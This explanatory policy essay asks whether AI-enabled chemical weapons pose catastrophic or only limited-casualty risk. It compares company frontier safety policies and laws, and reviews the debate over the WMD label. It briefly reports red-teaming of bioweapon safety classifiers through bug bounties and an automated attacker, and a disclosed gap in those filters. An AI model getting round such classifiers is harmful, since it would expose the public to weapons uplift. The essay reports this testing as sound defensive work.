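# Whether AI-enabled chemical weapons pose a catastrophic or only a limited-casualty risk

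## Chemical weapons, industrial chemicals and the meaning of "catastrophic"

AI companies and the governments that regulate them usually group chemical weapons with biological, radiological and nuclear ones (CBRN), out of concern that a capable model could help a person or a small group do what used to take a state or a team of experts. The same policies therefore cover both a poison gas attack and a deliberately started pandemic. Specialists disagree about whether the two belong together. Many conclude that a chemical attack can only hurt a limited number of people, because a chemical does not multiply and pass from one person to the next, as some pathogens do. Others reply that terrorists have turned to chemicals more often than to any other unconventional weapon, and that a single attack could kill thousands.

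Chaudhry and Klein (2024) treat chemical and biological weapons as one policy problem in *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, a brief for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Hersman and Nelson (2026) object in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, an essay in *Time* magazine, that pandemic viruses are a poor stand-in for other weapons of mass destruction. They argue that the technical steps toward a chemical weapon are different, and that threats that look minor beside a pandemic "could still kill many". In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) complain that imagined AI-enabled bioweapons fill the headlines while Russia continues to use a real chemical agent in Ukraine. The disagreement is partly about evidence, but much of it is about what the terms mean, so they need to be defined first.

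### What counts as a chemical weapon

A chemical weapon is a toxic chemical, or a device built to release one, that someone uses or intends to use to kill or harm through its toxicity. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, defines a toxic chemical in its guide *What is a Chemical Weapon?* as one that "can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm" by acting on living processes. According to the guide, such a chemical counts as a weapon under the treaty unless its holder has a permitted purpose for it and an amount that fits that purpose. Chlorine is therefore an ordinary supply at a waterworks but a chemical weapon if its holder intends to poison people with it.

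A chemical warfare agent is a chemical that militaries developed as a weapon, such as sarin, which attacks the nervous system. A toxic industrial chemical is a poisonous substance that ordinary industry makes, stores and transports in bulk, such as chlorine. The categories overlap, since armies used chlorine in the First World War and the OPCW lists it as a choking agent. In practice, they differ in how easy they are to obtain. Sarin has almost no peaceful use and the Chemical Weapons Convention severely restricts it, whereas companies trade chlorine every day. An argument about help with making sarin therefore does not necessarily apply to help with misusing a chemical that is already on the market.

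The border between chemical and biological weapons is also unclear. Toxins, such as ricin from the castor bean, are poisons that living things produce, and the law treats them as both chemical and biological weapons. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024), a review of American strategy that Congress requested, covers biologically derived molecules but leaves bacteria, viruses and fungi to a sister committee on biology. It describes this division as a practical choice that is "not without problems". These cases matter less to a dispute about scale than they might seem to, because a toxin cannot reproduce after release and in that respect behaves like a chemical.

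If overdose deaths count as chemical weapons deaths, the totals become enormous and no longer indicate what an attacker could do. The National Academies' committee said that the opioid epidemic in the United States is not chemical terrorism, however many people it kills, and that pain medicines are not in themselves chemical weapons. Arnold and Mauroni object for similar reasons to the recent official practice of classifying fentanyl as a weapon.

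The Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its members to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and obliges them to destroy any they hold. In July 2023 the OPCW (2023) announced that it had verified the destruction of the last declared stockpile, which belonged to the United States, bringing the total destroyed to more than 72,000 tonnes. Not all chemical weapons had been declared, however. In May 2026 the OPCW disclosed that dozens of chemical bombs and rockets had been found that Syria's fallen Assad government had never reported, according to the Associated Press article *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Syria amended its declaration in June, and inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August, according to the Security Council briefing in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026).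 The search continues, and an OPCW team found more suspected weapons equipment in early November, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a dispatch from the Syrian state news agency.

The large state arsenals are mostly no longer a possible source of warfare agents for attackers outside government, but industrial chemicals are as available as before.

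### Deaths and casualties

Casualties include both deaths and injuries. Chemical weapons can cause far more casualties than deaths, and writers on both sides of the dispute quote whichever number suits their argument.

The gap between injuries and deaths comes mainly from dose. A poison that kills at a high dose usually has milder effects at a low one, and in any release a few people take in a large dose while many more take in a small one. According to the OPCW, the effects of nerve agents range from sweating, headache, blurred vision and difficulty breathing to seizures, paralysis and unconsciousness at higher doses. The OPCW also notes that blister agents such as mustard cause many casualties, but only a small percentage of them are deaths. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway also injured far more people than it killed.

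Even so, mustard can leave survivors blind or with permanent lung damage, and hospitals have to treat everyone who arrives. A casualty figure counts someone blinded for life the same as someone who went home that evening. Readers who mistake it for a death toll will badly overestimate the attack, but counting only the deaths misses most of the harm.

A second confusion is between the harm from one attack and the total harm from many. Chaudhry and Klein write that chemical weapons caused millions of casualties in both world wars. This is historically imprecise, since armies used far less gas in the Second World War than in the First. Even if the figure were right, it would include injuries as well as deaths and cover years of fighting between states. It does not measure what one release could do, which is what matters when the attacker is a small group with an AI model.

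### Three meanings of "catastrophic"

People who call chemical weapons a catastrophic risk and people who deny it may be using quite different measures of risk. At least three are in use.

The most modest sense is mass casualties, meaning one event that kills or injures dozens to hundreds of people. This is close to ordinary usage in emergency services and to the official idea of a weapon of mass destruction. The definition that the National Academies' committee took from the US Department of Defense covers CBRN weapons "capable of a high order of destruction or causing mass casualties", without giving a number. An attack could be catastrophic in this sense without killing anyone, if it injured enough people.

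A stricter meaning of "catastrophic" is mass death, which requires thousands of deaths from one event and does not count the injured. An attack that killed twenty people and sent three thousand to hospital would meet the mass-casualty standard but fall far short of this one.

The most demanding meaning of "catastrophic" is harm on a global scale, which crosses continents and sets back humanity as a whole. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes a global risk program that deals with threats that could "permanently cripple or destroy humanity", such as nuclear war and the next pandemic. Much of the writing on extreme risks from AI is about harm on roughly this scale. A severe pandemic can cause such harm because the pathogen multiplies in its victims and travels with them, so the toll need not depend on how much was released.

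Some laws and company policies include a number in their definitions of "catastrophic", but the numbers differ, and in general discussion the word has no fixed meaning. Arnold and Mauroni make the same complaint about "weapons of mass destruction", which they call a "floating signifier", a term that takes whatever meaning the speaker needs. None of the three meanings covers harms such as panic and economic loss. The National Academies' committee lists a separate term, "weapon of mass effect", for weapons that cause this sort of harm.

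Suppose two analysts agree on all the facts: a typical chemical attack by a small group would kill a handful of people and injure some hundreds, the worst plausible one would kill two thousand, and no chemical attack could spread around the world. If one defines "catastrophic" by mass casualties and the other by global harm, the first will call chemical weapons a catastrophic risk and the second will not. More evidence about chemicals won't settle the matter, because they disagree about how the word should be used, and perhaps about which harms deserve the strongest precautions.

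Few people doubt that a chemical attack can hurt hundreds, and few claim that one could do lasting damage to the whole of humanity, so the answer under those two meanings of "catastrophic" is nearly settled before anyone looks at a case. Most of the informed disagreement is about the empirical question of whether a single attack by people without state backing could kill thousands.

The useful measure here is the casualty ceiling, the largest number of casualties that one attack of a given kind could plausibly cause. Almost any total is possible on paper if one assumes a perfect attack and a helpless population. Arnold and Mauroni warn against treating what is possible as plausible, and want historical data to be central to the assessment. But historical data only cover what past attackers managed, and the question here is whether AI changes what attackers can manage.

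### More attacks or larger ones

The standard word for AI's contribution is uplift, which means the help a model gives a person beyond what they could manage with other available sources. If someone would succeed with probability *p*₀ using search engines, textbooks and acquaintances, and with probability *p*₁ when they also have the model, the uplift is *p*₁ − *p*₀. A model can answer chemistry questions correctly and still give almost no uplift if any chemistry library holds the same answers. Uplift also depends on the person, because a novice may gain a lot from help that would be useless to a trained chemist, and only the chemist could use some other kinds of help.

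The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says developers are adding chat interfaces to specialised chemical and biological design software so that people without training can use it. The report finds little research on how much easier these interfaces make the software to use, and it calls their effect on overall risk unclear, particularly for novices rather than experts.

AI uplift might make chemical attacks more frequent, by bringing them within reach of more people, or make the worst attack larger. This distinction comes from work on biology. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) argued that language models may in particular lower the barriers to misuse, and that in combination with biological design tools they could also raise "the ceiling of harm". Both claims make sense for chemistry, but they need separate support there because chemicals, unlike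 pathogens, can't be engineered to spread more easily from person to person.

Chaudhry and Klein make both claims about drug-discovery software that researchers had used to search for poisons. They say such tools let more people identify toxic compounds, which is a claim about how often attacks happen. They also say the tools find new compounds for which no treatment exists, which might bear on how large attacks are, but only indirectly. Someone would still have to make the predicted compound, and a more poisonous substance does not by itself reach more people.

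It matters whether AI makes chemical attacks more frequent or makes a few of them far deadlier, because the two risks differ even when the expected harm is the same. Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose, for illustration, that there are two chemical attacks a year worldwide and each kills ten people, for twenty expected deaths a year. If AI triples the number of attacks and changes nothing else, the expected toll rises to sixty, with a small attack every two months on average that gives police, hospitals and chemical suppliers steady practice. If AI instead leaves the number of attacks unchanged but makes one in every hundred kill two thousand people, the average attack kills about thirty and the expected toll is again about sixty a year. An attack that kills two thousand people in a day then happens on average once every fifty years, and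 almost every other year looks like the years before AI.

The two effects can be hard to tell apart. If every attack has a small chance of going extraordinarily well for the attacker, more attacks make a very large one more likely, even if the casualty ceiling stays the same. AI might also make a clumsy group as capable as a competent one. The group's attacks would then do more harm than before, but no more than competent groups could already do. So evidence that AI helps novices is not by itself evidence that it raises the ceiling, and AI could add to the risk even if the ceiling stayed fixed.

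The dispute depends on three questions. How many people could one chemical attack plausibly kill or injure? Since toxic industrial chemicals are already available without AI, how much does AI add to the number of attacks or the size of the worst one? Given those answers, how much priority should chemical risk get relative to biological risk?

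## How AI companies and laws rank chemical risk beside biological risk

AI companies and lawmakers have had to decide how much priority to give chemical risk relative to biological risk, because their rules must specify which dangers call for special precautions. The companies' rules are mostly in frontier safety policies, public documents in which a developer explains how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards.

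Most of these policies mention chemical weapons. In METR's list of the threats each company covers, eight companies name chemical weapons directly or as part of CBRN, and a ninth, the South Korean company Naver, refers to "biochemical weaponization". Magic and G42 name only biological weapons, and Cohere names neither. But METR's summary of the threats the policies share labels this one "biological weapons assistance" and includes several companies' thresholds for all CBRN weapons under that heading. The label is only METR's shorthand, but the wording of the thresholds partly explains it.

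### Anthropic's thresholds for known and novel weapons

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has the most detailed wording. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. The policy doesn't label these thresholds, but elsewhere Anthropic calls them CB-1 and CB-2, where "CB" stands for "chemical and biological".

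CB-1 covers weapons that already exist. A model meets CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy "chemical and/or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damages". The "and/or" means that help with either kind of weapon is enough, so a model that could give this help with a sufficiently dangerous chemical weapon would meet CB-1 even if it were useless for biological weapons.

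The policy is less clear about how dangerous the weapon has to be. Anthropic attaches no number to "catastrophic damages", so nobody could work out from the text how many deaths a chemical weapon would have to threaten before it counted. Anthropic gives an explicit global yardstick for novel weapons and none for known ones, which suggests that it wanted CB-1 to cover smaller events as well. It therefore seems too strict to read "catastrophic damages" in the same sense as "catastrophic risk", which, according to a note near the start of the policy, refers generally to the most severe potential harms from AI, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Under that reading, a chemical attack that killed two thousand people would probably fall short, and CB-1 would name chemical weapons but exclude them in practice.

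A model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that Anthropic regards as the main barrier to developing novel chemical and biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic asks whether a well-resourced team that would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists could use the model to take a project from design to deployment. According to the notes, the team might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from leading programs, and the "small number" could be in the hundreds. "Otherwise" means something like a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

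According to another note, Anthropic has in mind, in particular, weapons that could cause events with consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". The pandemic killed millions of people and disrupted almost every country, so this means a global catastrophe. The words "in particular" leave some room for lesser weapons. Even so, the pandemic comparison in CB-2 applies to chemical and biological weapons alike.

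Anthropic has changed the wording several times. Version 2.2 of the policy, as METR quotes it, had thresholds called CBRN-3 and CBRN-4. CBRN-3 covered help for people with basic technical backgrounds and did not specify how destructive the weapon had to be. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current thresholds still cover chemical and biological weapons but no longer mention radiological or nuclear ones.

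Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons again on 26 May 2026. Its update log says the revision was meant to "better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of changes to companies' terms, the older wording focused on "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic described the new wording as a clarification.

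Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026), which lists the company's safety goals, seems to preserve the older version in a passage dated February 2026, which refers to damages "far beyond those of past catastrophes in this category such as COVID-19". If that was the earlier standard, the required harm has dropped from far worse than COVID-19 to about as bad. This is a substantial change for biology but makes almost no difference for chemistry, since both standards are far above what most specialists expect from a chemical attack.

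### OpenAI's joint category

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) puts biological and chemical capabilities in a single "Tracked Category", while cybersecurity and AI self-improvement each have their own. Each category has a High and a Critical level. OpenAI requires safeguards before release if a model reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

In the text that METR quotes, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create "known biological or chemical threats". A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The definition treats biological and chemical threats equally. OpenAI measures the assistance against the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline makes the threshold easier to reach than a strict test of uplift would, because OpenAI does not subtract the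 help that other companies' models have offered since then.

OpenAI's Critical level gives more weight to biological threats. A model reaches it by meeting either of two criteria. The first is that it can enable an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", such as something comparable to a new agent in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's top risk class of biological agents, which is OpenAI's example. The second is that, when connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of "a regulated or novel biological threat" without human intervention. A sufficiently dangerous new chemical could in principle meet the first criterion. The second criterion covers only biological threats, so a model that could do the equivalent work on a chemical agent by itself would not be Critical on that ground.

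OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This is close to the mass-death meaning of "catastrophic", but it also counts grave injuries. A chemical attack could therefore qualify without killing thousands if it gravely injured thousands, though people who recovered within a day would not count.

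These definitions may change. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date back to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The immediate reason was cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The announcement still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework.

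### Where other companies separate the two

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as METR quotes it, has a single numbered level for misuse of CBRN weapons. A model reaches the level if the uplift it gives actors with low to medium resources results in "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Because the standard is expected harm, a model could in principle reach the level by making severe attacks more likely, even if the worst possible attack stayed the same. That standard would fit chemical weapons, since one of the main worries about them is that more people will try to use them. However, the level has no figure for "severe scale", so whether it covers chemical attacks depends largely on where Google DeepMind sets that threshold.

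Meta comes closest to an explicit ranking. Its Frontier AI Framework, in the version that METR compared in December 2025, describes three chemical and biological outcomes:

- the spread of known "medium-impact biological and chemical weapons" to people of low or moderate skill;
- the spread of high-impact biological weapons among highly skilled actors;
- the development of high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities.

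Meta includes chemical weapons only in the first category. In one scenario in the second, a skilled, well-resourced group improves a medium-impact biological agent until it matches a high-impact one. Meta lists no equivalent scenario for a chemical agent, so in effect it treats only biological weapons as able to move from medium to high impact.

Meta still treats chemical weapons as potentially catastrophic, though it ranks them below the worst biological ones. Its list of scenarios includes the medium-impact ones, and Meta says that it chose its scenarios because each is "potentially sufficient to produce a catastrophic outcome". If Meta finds that a model would uniquely enable one of them and it cannot mitigate the risk, it commits to stopping development, which is its most drastic response.

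Microsoft is at the other end, with a single four-step scale, from low to critical, for all CBRN weapons. The steps depend on who gets help and with what. Giving an expert some help with a known threat is rated medium, and significantly lowering the barriers for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known threat is rated critical. The scale doesn't distinguish a chemical from a virus, or an attack that could kill ten people from one that could kill a million. Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA also use the CBRN grouping.

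Magic's and G42's policies do not cover chemical risk. Magic's threshold is a model that would let a non-expert "synthesize a viable pandemic agent" or let an expert make a novel biological threat. G42's concerns people with only introductory experience of biology, or new biological weapons with much greater potential for damage. Leaving out chemical risk makes sense if a company worries only about pandemics, but it would be harder to defend if the company also wanted to prevent attacks that kill hundreds.

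Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, are more open about their ranking than most. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report on the risks of current models, they say they prioritise biological threats and include chemical ones for completeness.

In most policies with more than one risk level, the lower level covers AI giving more people access to known weapons, and the upper level covers new or worse weapons. This is roughly the difference between more attacks and larger ones. The lower level usually covers chemical weapons as fully as biological ones. The upper level either omits chemical weapons, as at Meta, or names them but takes its examples and scale of harm from biology, as at Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft is the clearest exception.

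### What the laws count

The main laws and codes on advanced AI group chemical weapons with biological, radiological and nuclear weapons without ranking them. They differ from company policies mostly in how much potential harm a risk must involve to be covered.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets a low threshold for catastrophic risk. It defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than a billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. One way a model might do so is by giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Deaths and serious injuries count toward the same total, so an attack that seriously injured sixty people and killed nobody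 would meet the threshold. In the passage that METR quotes, the act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The act does not ban models that pose such a risk.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, defined "critical harm" as at least a hundred deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, with CBRN weapons among the causes. Later amendments aligned the act with California's, including its definition of catastrophic risk, which lowered the casualty threshold to more than fifty people.

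The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and accidents as one of the systemic risks that companies with the most advanced models must assess. This risk includes both lower barriers for attackers and a greater impact from their attacks. The code gives no number of deaths or injuries, and companies set their own risk tiers. According to METR, which quotes the code, the tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached.

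The table compares the main company policies with the laws.

| Policy or law | Does it name chemistry? | Is chemistry separate from biology? | What scale of harm counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons (CB-1) | Yes | No | "Catastrophic damages"; no number |
| Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2) | Yes | No | In particular, comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| OpenAI, High | Yes | No | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
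| OpenAI, Critical | In the category's title | No, but the examples are biological | As for High |
| Google DeepMind, level 1 | Yes, within CBRN | No | "Severe scale"; no number |
| Meta | Yes, as medium-impact | Partly: only biology can be high-impact | "Catastrophic outcome"; no number |
| Microsoft | Yes, within CBRN | No | No number |
| Magic and G42 | No | Biology only | No number |
| California, SB 53 | Yes, within CBRN | No | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
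| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Yes, within CBRN | No | As in California |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, within CBRN | No | No number |

The differences in scale matter far more for chemistry than for biology, because a severe pandemic would exceed every figure in the table. But suppose an AI model helped someone carry out a chemical attack that killed twenty people and sent three thousand to hospital, forty of them with serious injuries. With sixty people dead or seriously injured, the attack would meet the thresholds set by California and New York. It would fall far below OpenAI's threshold of thousands and nowhere near the scale of COVID-19. Meta might well class it as an attack with a medium-impact weapon. Google DeepMind and Microsoft would have to judge for themselves whether it was severe enough.

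A moderately large chemical attack can therefore meet the legal standard for catastrophic risk but may not meet a company's internal one. Some companies keep the two standards in separate documents. Anthropic says its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and it addresses the thresholds in laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company's practices align with California's law and the EU code, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The document's definition of systemic risk includes "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", which closely follows California's wording. A company in this position may have to report to a regulator on a chemical risk that falls below the thresholds in its own policy.

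### Safeguards and staff

The grouping has its largest practical effect on safeguards, because companies use safeguards built mainly for biology to cover chemistry too. Anthropic applies its current set, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to its most powerful models, on the ground that they can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds produce chemical or biological weapons, which is the wording of CB-1. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of one of these models, notes that Anthropic already treats several Claude models this way.

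Anthropic described the design in October 2024, while it was still planning these protections. Access controls would tailor safeguards to each customer, so that a vetted partner with a beneficial use could have some of them adjusted. Classifiers, separate AI models trained to recognise dangerous material, would check both the user's input and the model's output, and could stop an answer partway through. Other monitors would examine finished conversations in more detail, and a response team would deal with any newly discovered way round the safeguards. At that stage the protections were meant to cover all CBRN weapons. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's post explaining its 2026 rewrite of the policy, describes the ASL-3 standard for released models as primarily about chemical and biological weapons.

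This arrangement provides some safeguards against chemical weapons that might not have existed otherwise. Because CB-1 covers chemical "and/or" biological weapons, evidence that a model can help with biological weapons is enough to bring in safeguards against both, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous in chemistry. But a company can also meet its own policy without finding out how dangerous the model is in chemistry, or whether the safeguards work as well for chemistry as for biology.

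Most of what Anthropic has published about testing its safeguards concerns biology. Between April and September 2026 it ran bug bounties, in which it pays outsiders to find weaknesses, on its "biological weapons classifiers". It then compared the results with those of an automated system it had built to attack the same classifiers. The automated system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three classifier generations, and it took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. Anthropic reports in the roadmap no similar exercise for chemical weapons. The reviewers at MCNAIR likewise note that the newest automated test they know of for CB-2 was biological and covered the design of RNA sequences.

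Accounts of safeguard failures show the same emphasis on biological weapons. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its filters in a Risk Report, one of the regular assessments its policy now requires. The gap lasted eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The disclosure is in a section on chemical and biological weapons, but the headline mentions only bioweapons. Headlines are weak evidence of how a company works, and a classifier with "biological" in its name may also block chemical questions. Anthropic may also test its chemical safeguards more than it publishes. But outsiders can judge the biological safeguards much better than the chemical ones from the public record.

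In 2026 Anthropic set out to recruit a specialist in chemical weapons and explosives, which suggests that it does not treat chemistry as a minor part of biological risk. The pairing is unusual because explosives do not appear in the thresholds of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic says it handles other concerns through its Usage Policy, the rules on what customers may do with its models, and an expert on both subjects would presumably be useful there. The job suggests that, at least for some purposes, Anthropic groups chemical weapons with conventional weapons that kill people in one place rather than with pandemics. A single job is weak evidence, however, and Anthropic still says it gives priority to biology because the worst biological attacks would do the most harm.

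On paper, the American laws, the EU code, and Microsoft's and Google DeepMind's CBRN levels treat chemical and biological risk equally. So do Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds concerning novices and known weapons, but the two companies' upper thresholds put biological risk first. Meta and most published safeguard testing also put biological risk first, and Magic and G42 consider only biological risk.

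## The case that chemical attacks have a low casualty ceiling

Poisons, unlike some diseases, do not spread from person to person. This is the main reason for ranking biological risk above chemical risk. It is also the starting point of the argument that a chemical attack can only hurt a limited number of people. The version below combines points that writers on weapons policy have made for decades, mostly without AI in mind.

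A chemical harms only the people it reaches. People near a release may carry traces on their clothes that hurt rescuers, but their bodies do not make more of the chemical. It dilutes as it spreads and breaks down over time, so the danger falls with distance and eventually passes. In *The End of "WMD"*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace article, Cirincione (2005) writes that chemical weapons "inflict relatively limited damage over small areas and dissipate fairly quickly".

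An attacker who wants more victims needs more material. Political scientist John Mueller argues this in a 2013 article on Syria on the website of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He writes that a single nuclear weapon can cause massive destruction, but an attacker has to use many chemical weapons to do extensive damage, "just like conventional weapons".

Large amounts of chemical agents are also harder to make, move and hide than small ones. In *Addressing Chemical Terrorism*, his commentary on the National Academies' report, Mauroni is sure that limited money and skill will keep terrorist groups from making high-quality warfare agents in large quantities. Countries with advanced industries do not face those limits.

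Finally, the harm stays in one place and comes to an end. Emergency services can close off the area and treat the people who were in it, and no new cases appear in another city a month later. In the peer-reviewed article *Farewell to WMD*, Enemark (2011) adds that a chemical attack leaves some time for evacuation and that a government can issue protective gear. These measures help most when the authorities expect an attack, because commuters caught without warning won't have masks.

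### What person-to-person spread adds

Suppose an attacker infects one person, and everyone who catches the infection passes it to two others. After one round of transmission, three people have had it, after two rounds seven, and after ten rounds 2,047. The total after *n* rounds is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. After 20 rounds it exceeds two million without any further action by the attacker.

If each case infects *R* others on average, one initial case leads to a total of 1 + *R* + *R*² + … + *R*ⁿ cases after *n* rounds of transmission. For a chemical, *R* is zero, so the total stays at the number of people poisoned by the release itself. By comparison, an infection that starts with 100 people and has an *R* of 2 reaches a total of 204,700 cases after ten rounds.

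The example is simplified, because in a real outbreak *R* falls as people become immune, stay at home or get treatment. If *R* stays below one, the outbreak dies out. At *R* = ½, for example, each initial case leads to about two cases in total, including itself. A contagious disease can therefore cause an enormous number of casualties but need not, and Cirincione thinks prompt inoculation and quarantine could limit the number of victims of a biological attack.

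A chemical release cannot harm more people than the number of harmful doses it contains, and it will harm far fewer because most of the material reaches nobody. No one in the dispute denies this. But the limit is not necessarily low. A large enough release could in principle harm thousands of people, even if none of them passed the chemical on to anyone else.

So the argument needs a second, empirical premise that the people we are worried about cannot get enough material and release it effectively. Mauroni's remark about money and skill supports this premise for warfare agents that a group has to make for itself, but much less for chemicals that industry has already made and stores in bulk.

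### Anthropic's explanation of its priorities

In its September 2025 post *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*, Anthropic says it focused its early testing and safeguards for CBRN weapons on biological ones because of their potential consequences.

In the post, Anthropic gives two reasons for special concern about biology. One is the scale of a successful attack, since the effects of a virus could spread far beyond the initial target in a way that Anthropic calls "qualitatively different from weapons with more local effects". Anthropic does not name these weapons, but they clearly include chemical weapons and conventional explosives. It claims only a qualitative difference and does not estimate how many people a local weapon could kill, so its claim is compatible with a chemical attack that kills thousands.

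The other reason is that the materials for biological work have become easier to get, as synthetic DNA has become cheaper and standard laboratory supplies easier to buy. AI lowers the remaining barriers, which are information and know-how. This affects how likely a biological attack is rather than how large it could be, so it would be a concern even if no pathogen were contagious. Anthropic does not discuss in the post whether anything similar is happening in chemistry.

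All the experiments Anthropic describes are biological too. In one set of trials, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and the people with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors. Anthropic calls such written exercises imperfect proxies for a real attempt. In an earlier laboratory pilot with eight participants, Anthropic found no evidence that Claude helped, though everyone did surprisingly well with or without it.

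Anthropic places AI-assisted biological attacks among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios" and says its own staff disagree about how large the risk is. Its case for prioritizing biological risks therefore depends heavily on the size of the worst outcome. Someone who gave more weight to likely, smaller attacks could accept every fact in the post and still want more attention given to chemical weapons.

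### The dispute over "weapons of mass destruction"

Scholars were arguing about whether to call chemical weapons "weapons of mass destruction" (WMD) long before anyone worried about AI. According to Enemark, a United Nations commission first defined the term in 1948 and included "lethal chemical and biological weapons" along with atomic ones. But for the next four decades, people used it almost entirely for nuclear weapons.

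The broader use of "weapons of mass destruction" became common around the end of the Cold War. American law defined the term in 1992 to cover chemical and biological weapons, and Congress added radiological weapons and explosives in 1994. Mueller points out that muskets from the Revolutionary War would now qualify. Enemark reports that by 2006 the researcher Seth Carus had found more than forty definitions in use.

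Most critics of the "weapons of mass destruction" (WMD) label began with lethality. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky argued that, for a given weight of munitions, chemical weapons are less lethal than nuclear ones "by many orders of magnitude". He thought they also fall far short of what biological weapons might do, although he called that potential undemonstrated and uncertain. In *Dismantling the Concept Of 'Weapons of Mass Destruction'* (1998), he suggested "weapons of indiscriminate destruction" or "weapons of terror" as better names. Ashton Carter, later US Secretary of Defense, wrote in *How to Counter WMD* (2004) that ordinary explosives are nearly as deadly as chemical weapons, which "hardly deserve the WMD label". He wanted policy to concentrate on nuclear and biological weapons. Enemark goes furthest and calls any comparison between chemical and nuclear weapons "risible".

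They also thought the label led to bad decisions. Cirincione argues that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, talk of WMD lumped together the possibility that Iraq still had some anthrax-filled shells and the very unlikely possibility that it had nuclear bombs. For this reason, he and his co-authors dropped the term from *Deadly Arsenals*, Carnegie's survey of the world's weapons programs. Enemark cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's worry that the label might make chemical weapons more attractive to some governments by giving them some of the prestige of nuclear weapons.

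After the invasion of Iraq, American intelligence seems to have defined WMD more strictly. In the glossary of a September 2004 report on Iraq's weapons, the CIA counted chemical and biological weapons as WMD only if they were of a certain size, which excluded single artillery rounds. Enemark finds this curious because President Bush had made no such distinction when he argued for war.

Mauroni applies the same criticism to terrorism, writing that many chemical incidents will not cause mass casualties and will "fall far short" of the WMD category. He does not conclude that they are unimportant. He considers chemical terrorism the most likely form of WMD terrorism, and he thinks its small casualty counts are a problem because they lead senior officials to lose interest. He also accepts the National Academies' finding that chemical terrorism has hurt more people than biological or radiological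 terrorism, but he attributes this largely to the rarity of the other two.

The label "WMD" also has defenders. Zachary Kallenborn, a security consultant, argues in *In Defense of 'WMD'* that grouping these weapons together has supported some of the most successful arms control in history. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council have joined the treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while the United States, Russia and China have stayed out of the treaty banning landmines. Kallenborn adds that "CBRN" is no better at separating large harms from small ones, since, read literally, it puts a criminal who throws acid in the same class as a nuclear power.

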